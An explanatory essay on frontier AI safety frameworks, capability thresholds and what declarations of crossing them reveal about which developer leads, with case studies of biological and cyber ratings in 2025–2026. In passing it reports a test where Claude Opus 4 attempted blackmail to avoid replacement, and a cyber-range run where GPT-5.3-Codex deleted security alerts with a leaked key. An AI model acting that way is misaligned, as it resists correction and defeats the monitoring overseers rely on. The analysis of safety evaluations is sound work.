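# Announcing that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold: what rivals, investors and governments infer about who leads

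## What a capability threshold is and what it means to declare one crossed

A safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer states which abilities would make its models dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. A capability threshold is the level at which an ability calls for stronger protection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since begun to ask for such documents, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the new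 rules (OpenAI, 2026).

Since May 2025, several developers have announced that a model has reached a capability threshold, or that they cannot rule this out. Such a declaration is both a safety notice and news about how capable the developer's models are, and rivals, investors and governments have reasons to read it as news. What they can properly infer about who leads depends on what the threshold is, who decided that the model had crossed it, and how the developer worded the result.

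### From a named harm to a safeguard

A developer sets a capability threshold by first naming a harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if it can measure the capability and trace a plausible route from the model to such a harm. People must also have been unable to cause the harm with the tools available around 2021, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that meet these criteria are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

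Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) examines the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and defines thresholds by the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. A threshold is therefore a claim about the world, such as that a novice could now make a particular weapon, rather than a test score. Developers have to judge from test scores whether the claim is true, and much of the difficulty lies in that step.

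Developers check whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing for uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from using the model, compared with other available tools. Google calls its tests early warning evaluations, and it gives the model extra software and computing time to approximate what users could get out of it. When it announced version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology knowledge tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

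People who work for the developer then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review of the company's risk assessments only when it has heavily redacted a report on a model that can automate AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but that review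 does not assess whether its conclusions were right.

The last step is to apply safeguards. Some limit what users can do with the model, and others protect it from theft. Anthropic first activated its stronger deployment and security protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added classifiers, programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls caps the rate at which data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a trained model.

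Crossing a threshold does not automatically lead to a public announcement. Google aims to share information with government authorities if a model past a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, which is much narrower than a promise to announce every crossing. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks than its predecessors, but only if the risks concern automated research or a system that might act against its developer's intentions. Developers therefore have some freedom over when and how prominently to declare a crossing, and outsiders can reasonably wonder how they use it.

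### The thresholds side by side

The table paraphrases Anthropic's wording from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google's from April 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is a way to use a flaw to break in.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer then does |
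|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons, and to deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Keeps ASL-3 protections, or better, in place |
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Adds safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |
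| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Without human intervention, produce working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems; or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
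| Google: CBRN uplift level 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Writes a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before release, and tightens security |
| Google: cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same |

Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold slightly below each. A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next scheduled assessment. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the scheme, it said it wanted to test often enough to have warning before a model reached a critical level. In April 2026 Google added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, so news that a Google model has reached a level in the CBRN domain could now refer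 to a tracked level, an alert threshold or a critical capability level.

Anthropic's row would have looked different a year earlier. The old threshold covered all four CBRN categories, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, and a firm rule tied release to it. Under the earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if they had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it no longer commits to doing alone. For future capability levels, Anthropic also replaced fixed lists of controls with a requirement for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Its stated reasons were that one company might find some of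 the higher requirements impossible to meet, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected.

Anthropic says it had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly did not happen, it says, partly because its own uncertainty weakened its public case.

Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If Anthropic cited this clause to justify a delay, it would therefore be claiming to be ahead. Observers could infer much less from the absence of a delay, since Anthropic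 might have no such model, have its safety argument ready, or think a rival is close behind.

An observer can't tell which company is ahead by comparing the tiers, even in biology, where the three texts look most alike. OpenAI's threshold concerns creating a known threat, while Anthropic's extends to deploying it. On a literal reading, a model that helped a novice to produce an agent but was of little use in spreading it would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons, and for its higher threshold, on novel weapons, it suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. Google's thresholds are also based on expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how good the defences are, as well as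 on the model.

The companies' thresholds can't be compared in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has two tiers, Google has one and Anthropic has none. Anthropic could build the world's best hacking model and still have no cyber threshold to declare crossed. The terms are also easy to confuse, because OpenAI uses "Critical" for its upper tier, while Google calls all of its main thresholds "critical" capability levels.

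OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating in September 2026. The Michael Dukakis Institute objected that nobody outside the company could say whether that level corresponded to any other developer's, because OpenAI had written the scale and done the grading. This is a fair objection to comparing ratings, but an outside tester with access to two models can still compare their abilities by giving them the same tasks.

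Even one company's ratings are hard to compare over time. OpenAI graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical until April 2025, when it dropped the lower two grades. In the LessWrong essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentator regretted the change because the lower grades had helped readers place each model on a scale. A model that has just reached High and one that falls just short of Critical carry the same label. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise the framework again.

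### Reached, not ruled out, expected

Press reports often confuse three different statements. One is a developer's judgement that a model has reached a threshold. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Or the developer may say that it cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold, which makes the declaration precautionary. OpenAI had said this about Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had said it about Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while stating that it lacked definitive evidence. A precautionary declaration depends partly on how precise the tests are. Suppose that a threshold lies at 90 on an imaginary scale of ability, and that a developer's tests can only place its model between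 60 and 100. The developer cannot rule the threshold out, but it could if better tests placed the same model between 70 and 80. So a precautionary declaration may result from a strong model, weak tests, or both, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

Anthropic's rules at the time made such declarations likely, because they required stronger safeguards for any model that the company had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. As models improve, the company can show this for fewer of them. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and rested on assessments that were more subjective than the company would like.

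The remaining statement is a forecast that a future model may well reach the threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it found that the model did not need ASL-3 protections but acknowledged a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would. OpenAI gave a similar warning in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. A forecast is evidence about what a developer expects, and perhaps about unfinished models that only its staff have seen, but it is not evidence that a model with the ability exists.

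Coverage of Astra in August shows how easily news reports can lose these distinctions. *OpenAI Pauses Astra at ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (Park, 2026) reported that the model had "crossed into" Critical capabilities, while *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had "neared" the threshold. At the time, OpenAI had said only that it did not know whether Astra had crossed the threshold, so an investor or rival who relied on either report would have been more certain than OpenAI was.

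### Signals, and three ways to read a declaration

Economists call an observable act a signal if others can infer from it something they cannot see. When someone selling a used car says "It runs beautifully," that is cheap talk, because saying it costs the seller nothing whether it is true or false. A one-year warranty can be a costly signal, which buyers believe because a seller without the claimed quality would not profit from sending it. If buyers will pay $1,000 more for a car with a warranty, and the seller should expect repairs of $200 on a sound car and $2,000 on a bad one, the owner of the sound car gains $800 by offering the warranty and the owner of the bad car loses $1,000. Only the sound car then comes with a warranty. If buyers paid $3,000 extra, both owners would offer one, and buyers could not use it to distinguish the cars.

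A declaration by itself is close to cheap talk, since outsiders cannot easily check it. The measures that accompany it may involve large sacrifices. A developer that pauses training loses time, and one that chooses restricted access, releasing a model only to organisations it has vetted, loses sales. But a sacrifice is a costly signal only if it is greater for developers with weaker models, just as the warranty costs more for the owner of a bad car. A developer with a mediocre model might lose very little by restricting a product that few people wanted, and then restricting access is easiest for the firm that the signal should expose.

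A declaration can be read in roughly three ways. The first is that the model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not. Even if this is true, it does not establish a lead, meaning how far one developer's best model is ahead of a rival's on some stated measure. The company that declares first may simply have tested first, or have a threshold where its rival has none, or be describing an unreleased model while observers compare it with products already on sale. The second reading is that the developer is cautious and acts on thin evidence, in which case a silent rival may have an equally capable model and a higher tolerance for risk. The third is that the declaration is promotion, and the developer talks about danger because it makes the model sound powerful, which attracts customers, investors and recruits.

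The readings can all be true at once, but each implies different evidence. If a declaration reflects a capability lead, independent testers should find the model ahead of its rivals on the same tasks. If it mostly reflects caution, they should find comparable models at companies that made no such declaration. Promotion is harder to detect, because a company can profit from a true statement as well as a false one. The best evidence of promotion would be a declaration that outside tests fail to support and that placed no burden on the company.

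This dispute began before the frameworks existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating program, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. Some researchers praised the restraint, while others accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Each side could take that as support for its view.

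## The biological declarations of 2025 and 2026

A rival cannot repeat most of the tests behind a biological declaration, because the developer often keeps the questions secret and tests a version of the model without safeguards. Its analysts have to rely on what the developer publishes, mainly the system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks. The claims in these documents are usually weaker than the headlines about them, and the documents reveal more about how the developer's models compare with each other than with other developers' models.

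### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 rules. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, and that it might remove them if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic decided on the protections before it knew how the model would perform. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get them, even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and expected to need practice. Anthropic would have activated ASL-3 for a wide range of possible models, so a rival could infer rather little from the activation alone and more from the test results.

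In the system card, Anthropic described a controlled trial of uplift in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times the control score. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

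Anthropic had calculated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times would add significant risk. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 times corresponds to a score of 70%. Opus 4's score was below that, at 63%, with a reported margin of 13 points either way. Anthropic judged this too close to the line to rule out ASL-3, which seems reasonable given such small groups.

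The upper line, a fivefold uplift, is harder to understand because the control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed this out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research group Epoch AI, and noted that Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores. In a reply quoted in the commentary *Claude 4 You*, someone who was apparently an Anthropic employee conceded that the metric was "a bit weird in the way it caps out." If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached a fivefold uplift over this control group. The trial was much better suited to clearing a model than to showing that it had crossed the threshold.

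Anthropic ran many other tests, and they did not all point the same way.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial, multiple of control score | Acceptable to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in | Lower | 0.55 | 0.83 |
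| Long virology task 2, success within five attempts | The same | Lower | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 27 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Unusual but harmless biological engineering, average score | None | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Opus 4's most concerning result was on the first virology task, where it passed the threshold that Anthropic treats as positive evidence for ASL-3. The task required a model to work through a realistic process for acquiring a pathogen, including the laboratory protocols, and most of the improvement over Sonnet 3.7 came from designing genetic sequences. Opus 4 did no better than its predecessor on weapons knowledge, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. In a test of designing DNA fragments that both assemble into a virus and evade DNA suppliers' screening, every model met one requirement but none met both. Deloitte's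 biosecurity staff spent three days probing the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at certain steps, but that its errors would have stopped many real attackers.

An analyst could reasonably conclude that Opus 4 was much better than Anthropic's previous models at long, multi-step biological work, and about the same at recalling dangerous facts. This conclusion is more credible because Anthropic ran the same tests on Sonnet 4 and applied the stronger protections only to Opus 4.

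The results show almost nothing about rivals. Anthropic's nearest thing to a comparison was its report that some outside testers thought Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested," and it did not name those models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists only Anthropic as having reported such a trial, so there was no competitor's figure to compare with 2.53. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but complained that outsiders could not tell how it would have done in Anthropic's trial.

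Ho and Berg thought the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, partly because written tests miss hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. But they thought the danger was still plausible and that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They also worried that developers have a reason to test too little or underreport dangerous abilities, because reporting one means taking on extra safety work. That counts somewhat against reading the declaration as pure promotion, though a company may find the publicity worth the extra work.

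In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a freelance journalist also accused Anthropic of breaking a September 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. The journalist objected that the policy in force at the release did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic claimed to have ruled out that Opus 4 needed it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated, and that since a revision in October 2024 the levels had referred to sets of safeguards, which Anthropic did not have to define in advance. Anthropic later added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist updated the article but maintained that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations," which the policy still lacked. In the update, the journalist also acknowledged that Anthropic had discussed the change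 in a marked-up document linked from its website.

The dispute was mainly about whether Anthropic keeps its word, but it also affects what a rival can infer. Outsiders can infer an upper limit on a model's abilities from a statement that it falls short of ASL-4 only if they know where that threshold is. In the system card, Anthropic described the ASL-4 danger as substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes and called its work on the subject "preliminary." By November 2025 it had a firmer definition, which the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes in part. Under that definition, a model would have to raise a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one.

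### ChatGPT agent and the High tier

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), dated 18 June, OpenAI forecast that its upcoming models would reach the High threshold and stated that o3, the reasoning model it had released that spring, remained below it. The company gave no test scores and acknowledged that its assessments rested on hard-to-test assumptions about weapons-making.

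The declaration followed on 17 July with the launch of ChatGPT agent, which combined web research, a remote browser and a terminal for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry, but said the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The scores explain the hesitation. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, and even the older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did best of the models tested but still scored below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI had previously published a score of 43% for o3 on the same test, then lowered it after further efforts to correct for contamination, which occurs when a model scores well by finding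 answers online. An analyst who compared the two system cards without reading this explanation would have thought that the agent was worse than o3.

Outside testers got similar results. Eight staff members of SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, found that the agent performed at roughly the level of o3, except on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources. They gave it 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, and it failed on them too. It correctly answered four of ten very difficult questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio considered some of these research abilities qualitatively new and particularly useful to a malicious user. The agent scored lower than o3 on parts of two other tests, but the product had apparently changed during testing and had begun to answer after a single short step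 of reasoning.

Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that had no safeguards. They saw substantial potential to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill, and that some of the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, but the clearest evidence of uplift was for more experienced people.

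OpenAI explained that its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, that the agent was an incremental improvement, and that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. This is sensible safety policy, but it makes the tier a poor measure of progress. If the threshold is 90 on an imaginary scale of ability, a model that improves from 89 to 91 changes tier, while one that improves from 60 to 88 does not, despite gaining fourteen times as much. A rival would have been wrong to infer a leap in biology from the new rating. The measured gain was mostly in research with tools, which competitors could see once the product was on sale.

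If these scores justified rating the agent High, then o3 had come close to warranting the same rating, and so had any competitor's model of similar ability, whether or not its developer had declared a threshold crossed.

OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had already forecast that its models would reach High and had treated one of them as High, so a lower rating for its new flagship would have been more surprising than a High one.

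### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model, a version of Gemini 2.5 built for slower and more thorough reasoning, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift. More study was needed to determine whether it had also reached the critical capability level. Because Google could not rule this out, it added safeguards before release.

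Google relied mainly on the judgement of 15 experts, eight internal and seven external, who worked through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They found substantial uplift over web searching in some parts of the process, but Google did not publish their numerical estimates. The model also scored higher than its predecessors on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test that Google reported. Outside groups that tested it separately found it sometimes inconsistent or inaccurate in ways that only an expert would catch.

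Near the front of the same document, Google compared Deep Think's scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge with those of OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and Deep Think was ahead on all of them. Google made no such comparison in biology. A developer that wants to advertise a lead can do so more clearly with a benchmark table, which lists competitors and their scores, than with a safety notice.

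Google had made a similar disclosure before, more quietly. Deep Think's predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift, and Google noted in the same model card that this was still the case.

Three companies issued biological notices within about ten weeks. The timing is weak evidence against a long lead for Anthropic in this area, since a developer far ahead would have been the only one to issue a notice for longer. The evidence is weak because the companies' thresholds differ, and because OpenAI and Google may have found it easier to declare after Anthropic had gone first and suffered no obvious harm.

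### From ASL-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

In 2026 Anthropic began assessing models against two newly named chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, much as the ASL-3 threshold did, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the model as the first assessed under Anthropic's February 2026 policy and describes the CB-1 threshold as likely crossed. That is a firmer judgement than Anthropic had made about Opus 4.

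Anthropic still finds that its models do not cross CB-2, but it has become less confident. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A model can do that and still fall below the threshold partly because Anthropic had reworded CB-2 shortly before. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company documents, notes that the earlier text focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams." To reach the threshold under the new text, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording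 sounds more demanding, and an outsider comparing findings from before and after the change can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the new wording.

An independent group examined the finding for a later model in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* and agreed that the model probably did not reach CB-2, but thought the evidence was thin. Anthropic's conclusion relied heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom commented on chemical weapons. In one automated test on designing RNA sequences, human participants were told to spend two to three hours, while the model had a budget of a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at a sister model's prices. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They also objected that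 Anthropic had not asked an outside organisation to check its chemical and biological conclusions, although it had done so for other risks.

The 2026 documents are more useful for ranking Anthropic's models against each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic said the same of Claude Sonnet 5, and added that it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. A competitor deciding which model to measure itself against would learn more from these statements than from the CB ratings.

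Even this ranking can mislead the competitor if it assumes that dangerous and general ability rise together. The commentator thezvi observed in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5 on many practical tasks but was weaker at offensive hacking and biological threats, partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training. If a developer can hold back dangerous skills this way, a model without a biological rating may still be the best for most customers.

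### Whether repeated declarations still count as news

In 2025 the declarations were news in their own right. Perrigo reported the activation of ASL-3 in a TIME exclusive, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that the company was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." Kaplan also said that a user could try to synthesise something like COVID and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this might be possible, so readers could take away either the uncertainty or the danger.

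TechRepublic instead emphasized prudence in its headline, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The first biological declaration also competed for attention with another finding in the same system card. In a test, Opus 4 had attempted to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, this finding was "grabbing more headlines."

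Press coverage of OpenAI and Google lost some of the companies' qualifications. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, wrote in Fortune that a High rating meant the model could help novices create known threats, though the article later quoted an OpenAI researcher who said the company could not be sure of that. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that Deep Think had crossed "a critical threshold" and "may have reached" the alert threshold. Google's position was nearly the reverse. It held that the model had reached the alert threshold, and it had not decided whether the model had reached the critical level.

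By September 2026, news stories about AI and biology were mainly about the people using the models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) covered a misuse report in which Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose work could have supported weapons development. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* described the five cases, including a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers had kept that researcher from using its stronger models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones had given only limited uplift. Neither story focused on the CB-1 rating, although Anthropic was by then treating several of its models as able to help novices with known weapons.

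These few articles are consistent with a signal becoming less informative as developers repeat it, though they are not a count of coverage. The first declaration could change a reader's mind about what AI models can do. After three developers had made one, and Anthropic had made CB-1 a routine entry in its system cards, readers could learn little from another about who was ahead. But two other changes would have reduced coverage even if readers still considered the ratings important. Anthropic announced ASL-3 in a post of its own but placed later findings inside long documents, and in 2026 hacking incidents took up much of the attention that AI risk receives.

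Anthropic itself later made its May 2025 declaration seem less significant. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reported the company's view that Claude Opus 4 had not been capable enough to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. This is consistent with the May 2025 decision, which concerned people with only basic training, whom even a mediocre adviser may help a lot. But it contradicted any rival who had taken ASL-3 to mean expert-level ability in biology.

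The documents and articles show what the companies and reporters said, but not what competitors' engineers or investors concluded, and those people may have ignored the ratings altogether. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, by Teran, a consultant at NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, offers one outside interpretation. It praises OpenAI's rating as responsible caution and also calls the agent "a significant leap forward" in AI capabilities. Teran attributed the leap to the product's combined functions and not to its rating, so the article is poor evidence that the declaration itself suggested a lead.

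Later outside testers also took the ratings as established. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI flagship, before its release in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability. SecureBio considered its finding about safeguards the most important. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused them all.

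More than a year after Anthropic activated ASL-3, some experts were still expecting a moment of alarm over AI and biology. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (5 September 2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety said that he and his colleagues were "anticipating a Mythos moment for AI and Bio," meaning a shock like the one Anthropic's Mythos model had caused in cybersecurity earlier that year.

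## The cybersecurity declarations of 2026

Developers can publish better evidence of hacking ability than of biological ability. When a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maintainers can confirm and fix it, but nobody can safely build a biological weapon to test a model's plan. OpenAI offered little evidence of this kind when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February 2026. Anthropic offered a great deal for Claude Mythos Preview in April, but gave the model no cybersecurity rating. Over August and September, OpenAI published both a rating for GPT-6 Astra and evidence of real flaws the model had found.

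### GPT-5.3-Codex

In the November 2025 system card for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future. The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was significantly better at security work but still fell short, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. As a precaution, it treated the model as High, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

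OpenAI had decided what to test by studying past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. All of them required three skills: finding flaws worth exploiting, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat the attack or escape notice. OpenAI chose a test for each skill and set a minimum score, which it calls a canary threshold. A model has to pass all three tests to count as High, but passing them does not prove that it is High, because the tests are easier than real attacks.

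GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, though it barely improved on GPT-5.2-Codex in two of them. It did no better on a set of professional hacking puzzles. On a test of exploiting flaws in web applications, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it scored 90%, up from 87%. Its large gain came on the Cyber Range, a set of 15 scenarios in which a model must plan and carry out an attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 and GPT-5.2-Codex in 8.

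OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted a single success as a pass, so this score doesn't measure how reliably the model succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, though the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of them. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex showed new behaviour when it set off the network's alarms, found a key that the test's designers had left in a log by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts.

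Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out the system card's uncertainty when he announced the result on X, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who read only his post on launch day would have thought the company was certain. By contrast, Irregular, a security firm that had tested the model for OpenAI, described High in its *Model Evaluation* as "a conservative deployment posture."

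A competitor did not need to rely on either, because it could test the model itself. Anyone who logged in could use the model's cyber functions by default, and only people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI monitored users and could send some risky requests to a weaker model, but a rival could still learn more from a week of its own testing than from the rating. The system card was mainly useful for showing that the model had improved at long operations with many steps. The rating also cost OpenAI few sales, so it was not much of a costly signal.

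### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when asked. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model to look for a security flaw, and left it to work alone. They preferred unknown flaws to standard tests because the model could not have memorised flaws that nobody had found.

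The oldest flaw was 27 years old and allowed an attacker to crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The team found it during about a thousand runs that together cost less than $20,000. Another had been in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, for 16 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Finding such an old and well-hidden flaw was impressive, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to use in an attack.

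The stronger evidence concerns exploitation, the step from knowing about a flaw to using it. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the experiment. The team also tried the models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from one to five, where five means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in May 2026, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that this skill had been one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

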